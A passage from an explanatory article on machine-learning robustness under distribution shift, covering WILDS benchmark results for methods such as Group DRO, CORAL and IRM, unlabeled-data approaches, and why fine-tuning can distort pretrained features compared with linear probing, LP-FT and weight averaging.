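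The ten datasets therefore show that natural shifts can seriously reduce accuracy in many fields, but they are little help in predicting how likely such a loss is in a new application. The loss depends on the task as well as the shift. Earlier studies of the same driving data found clear losses on harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each car.

### Methods designed for distribution shift

Koh and colleagues tested three methods that, unlike standard training, use the record of which example came from which domain:

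- **CORAL** (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the model's features.
- **IRM** (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which different domains would need different heads.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the error on whichever training domain currently has the highest.

In symbols, Group DRO looks for

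$$\min_f \; \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$ is the set of training domains. This is the minimax idea from Liang's early proposal, with a "safe" family that consists of the training domains and their mixtures. A new hospital is outside that family.

The methods generally failed to beat standard training. CORAL gained 1.8 points on iWildCam but lost 10.8 on Camelyon17, and IRM scored 8.2% on RxRx1, compared with 29.9% for standard training. On most datasets, tuning selected the weakest available penalty strength for both CORAL and IRM. On the molecule dataset, they fit even the training data poorly, with average precisions of 20.0 for CORAL and 15.9 for IRM, compared with 36.1 for standard training.

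The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still 22 points below the standard model's average of 92.2%. This improvement is unsurprising because all the test groups occur in the training data. But most of the gain came from balancing the classes. Toxic comments are a minority, and training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments was enough to raise worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. The remaining 0.8 points are well within the variation between training runs. CORAL and IRM also improved on standard training, to 65.6% and 66.3%, but their implementations included similar rebalancing.

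### Does unlabeled data help?

Robust self-training uses unlabeled data to protect models against small alterations. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), again with Liang as last author, tested whether unlabeled data also helps with real-world shifts. Their update, WILDS 2.0, added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the datasets and left the labeled data and metrics unchanged. It omitted Py150, because in code completion the next piece of code is its own label, and RxRx1, because unlabeled data of that kind is rarely available.

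They compared three approaches. The first, which CORAL uses, trains the model to produce similar features for labeled and unlabeled data. The second is self-training. Two versions, FixMatch and Noisy Student, also train the model to give consistent answers on altered copies of an image. The third is pretraining on the unlabeled data with a task that needs no labels. SwAV, for example, groups images into clusters and trains the network to put different views of the same image in the same cluster.

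These are the OOD scores on the three image classification datasets:

| Training method | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | FMoW (worst-region accuracy) | iWildCam (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no data augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Standard, with augmentation | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Standard, with true labels for the extra data | – | 58.7 | 44.0 |

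On Camelyon17, SwAV nearly eliminated the gap, with 91.4% accuracy at the new hospital and 92.3% in distribution. More than half of the improvement over standard training came from augmentation, which needs no unlabeled data. The augmentation included random color changes, which happen to resemble differences in staining.

The gain on FMoW was only 3 points. Training with true labels for the same extra images gave a worst-region accuracy of 58.7%, so the methods failed to extract a lot of useful information from those images. On iWildCam, no method beat standard training with augmentation. This may be partly because the unlabeled photographs came from additional cameras rather than the test cameras.

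The two self-training methods differ in when they create their pseudo-labels. Noisy Student, like robust self-training, generates them with a fully trained model, while FixMatch generates them from the start of training and keeps updating them. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this updating may hurt generalization.

No method clearly beat standard training on the other five datasets. The successful methods depend on augmentation, and researchers know much less about how to alter a sentence or a molecule without changing its label. Cropping can cause problems even with photographs, since it may remove some of the wheat heads that a model is supposed to find in a picture of a field. On the two text datasets, true labels for the extra data helped only a little. They raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 66.6% to 69.4%, so more data of the same kind is apparently not enough to fix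 poor accuracy on a neglected group.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues, including Liang, compared the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of many models. On iWildCam, FMoW and several variants of standard image collections, the results fell close to a straight line once the axes were rescaled, with models that had higher ID accuracy also having higher OOD accuracy. The line can lie well below the one that marks equal accuracy, so models can lose a lot of accuracy under a shift even when ID and OOD accuracy are almost perfectly correlated.

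A higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score doesn't prove that a method makes a model more robust, since the model may only be better in general. Koh and colleagues therefore ask developers to report both OOD and in-distribution (ID) scores. A method has made a model more robust to the shift only if the model's OOD score is higher than expected from its ID score.

The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17. In the original WILDS experiments, CORAL had the highest accuracy of the four training methods at the training hospitals (95.4%) and the lowest at the test hospital (59.5%). Accuracy at the test hospital also varied widely among standard models that differed only in their random starting point, and accuracy at the fourth hospital was a poor predictor of it.

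Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks with a strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data may be misspecified as tests of methods like IRM, which are meant to stop a model from relying on unstable clues, such as the background behind an animal. If a shift made those clues misleading, models that relied on them would gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on unfamiliar data, so the correlation would be weak or negative. A strong positive correlation suggests that relying on such clues does not hurt accuracy under the shift, in which case preventing that reliance would help little.

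This is a good reason not to dismiss IRM over its results on iWildCam or FMoW. The measured losses are still real, though, and this can't explain all the failures, because the three methods also failed on Camelyon17, where the correlation is weak.

Later progress on iWildCam has come mainly from larger pretrained models. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a compilation of published scores, lists a macro F1 of 41.4 for a large vision transformer with standard training, compared with the 32.2 that Sagawa and colleagues reported for a much smaller network. The best version of CORAL on the list scores 34.6. The top score is 46, from FLYP, a 2022 method for fine-tuning CLIP, which was pretrained on pairs of images and captions. The newest entries date from 2023, so current models may well do better.

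A score of 46 on new cameras nearly matches the original model's 47.0 on familiar ones. The gap has not necessarily closed, because a stronger model probably does better on familiar cameras too. Some recent papers also report accuracy on iWildCam, which is not comparable with macro F1. On new cameras, the original model had a macro F1 of 31.0 but an accuracy of 71.6%.

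## Why can fine-tuning make a good pretrained model worse on unfamiliar data?

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, since this tends to give higher accuracy on the new task than linear probing, which trains only the head. Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing can be more accurate when the test data differ a lot from the training data. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuned models averaged 59.3% accuracy out of distribution and linear-probed models 66.2%. Both methods start from the same pretrained features, so fine-tuning must do some harm that probing avoids.

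### How fine-tuning distorts features

The trouble starts with the head. Pretraining supplies the features, but the head for the new task is new, and developers usually start it from random weights or zeros. Fine-tuning then goes through these steps:

1. The first predictions are poor, even if the features are perfect, because the head is wrong.
2. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes every parameter that can reduce the error, so the head and the features change together.
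3. The features change only in directions that the training data cover. If no training slide contains a blue stain, for example, parameters that respond only to blue have no effect on the training error and stay as they were.
4. Training ends once the head and the changed features give the right answers together. On inputs from other directions, the model combines this head with features that have not changed, and the two no longer match.

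Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. In a small example with made-up numbers, each input has two coordinates and the correct output is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Pretraining has already found the perfect feature, with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$. The model multiplies this feature by a head $v$, so the ideal head is 1. All the training inputs, such as $(1, 0)$ with correct output 0.6, lie on the first axis.

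Linear probing fits the head $v$ so that $v \times 0.6 = 0.6$, which gives $v = 1$. The model is then right everywhere, including at $(0, 1)$, where the answer is 0.8.

Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and can also change the feature weights $(b_1, b_2)$. The second weight has no effect on the first axis, so it stays at 0.8. With very small training steps, the other two parameters follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(0.6 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(0.6 - v b_1)\,v .$$

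Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate and $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of $-0.36$. Training stops when $v b_1 = 0.6$, at about $v = 0.668$ and $b_1 = 0.898$. The model now predicts correctly on the first axis, but at $(0, 1)$ it predicts $0.668 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53$ instead of 0.8. Stopping earlier would not help, because the head rises steadily from 0 and the prediction at $(0, 1)$ is even lower before then.

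The example also suggests a remedy, *LP-FT*, which does linear probing first and then fine-tunes from the resulting head. In this example, fine-tuning would start at $v = 1$, where the training error is already zero, so the parameters would not change.

### What Kumar and colleagues proved

Theorem 3.3 in the paper covers networks with many inputs and several features. It assumes a two-layer linear network, in which the first layer computes features as weighted sums of the inputs and the second layer is the head. The pretrained features must be close to the ideal ones, and the OOD data must vary in directions outside the span of the training data, meaning that no weighted sum of training inputs can reproduce them. Under these assumptions, and barring some special alignments, the OOD error of fine-tuning stays above a fixed positive level throughout training. This level depends on how far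 the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$, as measured by

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big| .$$

In the example, $\varphi^2$ is 1 for a head of 0 and 0 for the head that probing finds. The proof relies on the same coupling between head and features. For the model to be accurate in directions that training doesn't cover, the head has to move close to the ideal one. But if the head moves that far, the features change a lot in the covered directions, and the model makes errors there.

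As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, probing's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. In distribution, fine-tuning has lower error if the features are imperfect, because it can correct them. Probing leaves the features fixed, and no head trained on them can fit the training data exactly.

The guarantee for LP-FT is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues proved that it has zero OOD error when the pretrained features are perfect, but so does probing alone in that case. They could not prove an upper limit on its error for imperfect features, so the evidence for LP-FT comes from experiments.

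### The results of 2022

The team tested all three methods on image classification, using several pretrained models. They chose settings such as the learning rate based only on ID accuracy.

| Method | ID accuracy (six datasets) | OOD accuracy (ten shifts) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

These results are an exception to the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, where models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. But the average hides large differences between the shifts:

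| Shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings) | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier model) | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| FMoW (North America to Africa and Europe) | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
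| Living-17 (other types of the same animals) | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 (other types of the same objects) | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| ImageNetV2 (a close copy of the ImageNet test) | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test) | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

Most of the gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven shifts, probing beats fine-tuning by an average of only 1.2 points. The DomainNet result is also hard to interpret, because probing was more accurate there even in distribution (89.4% versus 84.5%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, with about 20,000 images, was too small for fine-tuning. Part of the 24-point difference on DomainNet may therefore have little to do with the shift.

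LP-FT did at least as well as fine-tuning on all ten shifts. It scored 62.3% on Entity-30, slightly below probing but within the margin of error. On STL it scored 90.7%, more than 5 points above both other methods, so adapting the features can help with unfamiliar data if the head is good from the start.

### Is distortion really the cause?

Overfitting from fine-tuning for too long doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The team chose the stopping point and learning rate for both methods by accuracy on the OOD test data, which developers normally don't have. Fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, but probing was still more accurate, at 67.1%. This agrees with the theorem, which applies throughout training.

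The team also measured how far the features of Living-17 images moved during fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear theory features outside the training span don't move at all. There is stronger evidence that starting with a good head reduces this movement, since the distances with LP-FT were only 0.0011 and 0.0009.

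According to the theory, probing should lose its advantage if the pretrained features are poor. When the team used an older pretrained network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat probing on Living-17 by 71% to 66% out of distribution. The same happens in the two-dimensional example if the pretrained feature has weights $(0.28, 0.96)$. Probing then needs a head of 2.14 to fit the first axis, so it predicts 2.06 at $(0, 1)$, far above the correct 0.8. Fine-tuning from zero predicts 0.72.

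Probing should also lose its advantage if the shift is small. On CIFAR-10.1, which is nearly identical to the CIFAR-10 test set, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and probing scored 82.7%. LP-FT scored higher than both, at 93.5%.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

If the harm comes from moving the features too far, moving them part of the way back should help. WiSE-FT, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this by averaging the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

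$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} .$$

The method needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task. CLIP can, because it classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, May 2026) compares several ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes CLIP's features. The paper's own method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks these features down into a larger set of more interpretable ones. It adds a penalty when fine-tuning activates any of the interpretable features that were inactive before. A simpler alternative, the L2 penalty, adds the squared distance between CLIP's old and new features to the training error.

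| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Plain fine-tuning gained 13 points on ImageNet and nothing on the shifted versions, while the three methods that limit how much the model changes improved on both. Those three are practically tied out of distribution, especially since the figures for plain fine-tuning and WiSE-FT come from earlier papers. Keeping the features close to the original ones seems to matter much more than the exact method.

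This comparison omits LP-FT, which averaged between 60% and 61% in the 2022 experiments. Those experiments used the same CLIP model and the same four shifts, but different training settings. Plain fine-tuning scored 48% in 2022 and 59.1% here. The likely reason is that Kumar and colleagues started from a random head, whereas Wortsman's recipe, which Morelli and colleagues follow, builds the head from CLIP's descriptions of the classes. If so, a good starting head prevents much of the damage even without a separate probing stage.

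Staying close to the pretrained model is less useful when that model is bad at the task. On iWildCam's camera-trap photographs, CLIP has an OOD macro F1 of only 11.0 before fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning raises it to 35.6, the L2 penalty to 34.7, and WiSE-FT to 33.1 even with the best choice of $\alpha$. SAE-FT reaches 38.1, but its results vary by 1.6 points between runs.

Some of the damage from fine-tuning is reversible. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model that had learned to identify 200 bird species. Averaging its parameters equally with the pretrained ones raised accuracy on other birds from 71.6% to 82.3%, and on the 200 species from 91.1% to 91.5%. These results come from a single training run.

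Averaging is also used on language models, for a somewhat different purpose. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of early and late versions of a model from the same fine-tuning run. The early version gives more varied answers, and the late one is more accurate. The averaged model kept both advantages, so it was more likely to solve a hard mathematics problem in at least one of several attempts.

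### Why LP-FT works in language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that probing first also protects the features by increasing the norm of the head, a measure of the overall size of its weights. They studied RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 text classification datasets. On one that tests whether the model can judge if one sentence follows from another, probing increased the norm from 0.8 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.8.

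The head's weights grow because larger weights make the model more confident, and the classification loss on the training data keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in its correct answers. In probing, only the head can change, so all the growth happens there.

A large head protects the features because it amplifies changes in them. In Tomihari and Sato's approximation, one training step changes the features in proportion to the head's size and the output in proportion to the square of that size. Doubling the head's size therefore halves the feature change needed for the same change in output. Probing also leaves smaller errors to correct. When they artificially enlarged the head before fine-tuning, the features changed less, as expected.

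The disadvantage of LP-FT is overconfidence. At the confidence level where the mismatch was worst, the LP-FT model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 64 percentage points, compared with 53 for ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing each model's outputs by a constant, chosen on separate validation data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without changing the models' answers.

### Where probing loses

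Kumar and colleagues expected their findings to matter more as pretraining improved. Later experiments have had mixed results, even on DomainNet, which had shown the largest gap in 2022. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Of seven methods, probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%.

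In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on DomainNet's photographs and tested it on its other styles. Probing averaged 26.6%, fine-tuning 34.5% and LP-FT 36.8%. Probing was 9 points behind even on new photographs, which suggests that the frozen features lacked something the task needed. LP-FT still did better than fine-tuning, so a good starting head can help even when probing does worse than fine-tuning.

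LP-FT did not help in a test on PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to one set of questions and tested it on nine others. Fine-tuning a small number of added parameters averaged 62.6% out of distribution, compared with 59.3% for LP-FT, 55.0% for probing and 53.5% for WiSE-FT.

PaliGemma keeps the same structure and training objective during fine-tuning. It answers in words, as it did in pretraining, so it doesn't need a new random head, which is the cause of distortion in the theory. But keeping the objective is probably not enough alone. FLYP, which does this for CLIP, averaged 60.6% on the shifted ImageNet versions, only slightly above the 59.1% for plain fine-tuning. PaliGemma also had less accuracy to lose, since it averaged 37.2% on the nine OOD datasets before adaptation.

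Most large language models likewise keep their output layer, or head, when developers fine-tune them to generate text. Reward models, which score other models' answers, are an exception because developers usually build them by giving a language model a new, random head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) identifies the new head as a source of distortion and proposes keeping the original text-generating head alongside it, so that training also preserves the features needed to generate text.

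Linear probing can still compete with fine-tuning in large reward models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studies models that judge answers about images. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning matched a linear probe only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. On another, it still did worse than the probe at 32 billion. This is weak evidence of distortion, because the researchers stopped the largest fine-tuning run at step 150 of 400.

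Features can also change harmfully without a new head. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, November 2026) reported on 278 small models that differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining. The models had learned relations between cities, such as distances, and all did about equally well in pretraining. After fine-tuning on a new geometric task, their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models whose parameters changed less tended to do better, although the correlation was moderate ($r = -0.40$).

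Yang and Park then fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, on invented facts and tested whether it could combine two facts it had learned separately. Plain fine-tuning gave 22.2% accuracy, and penalizing changes to the model's features gave between 24.4% and 29.1%. Accuracy rose to 40.3% when they trained the model to imitate the features of a copy whose pretraining had gone better by chance, so better features helped more than preserving its existing ones.
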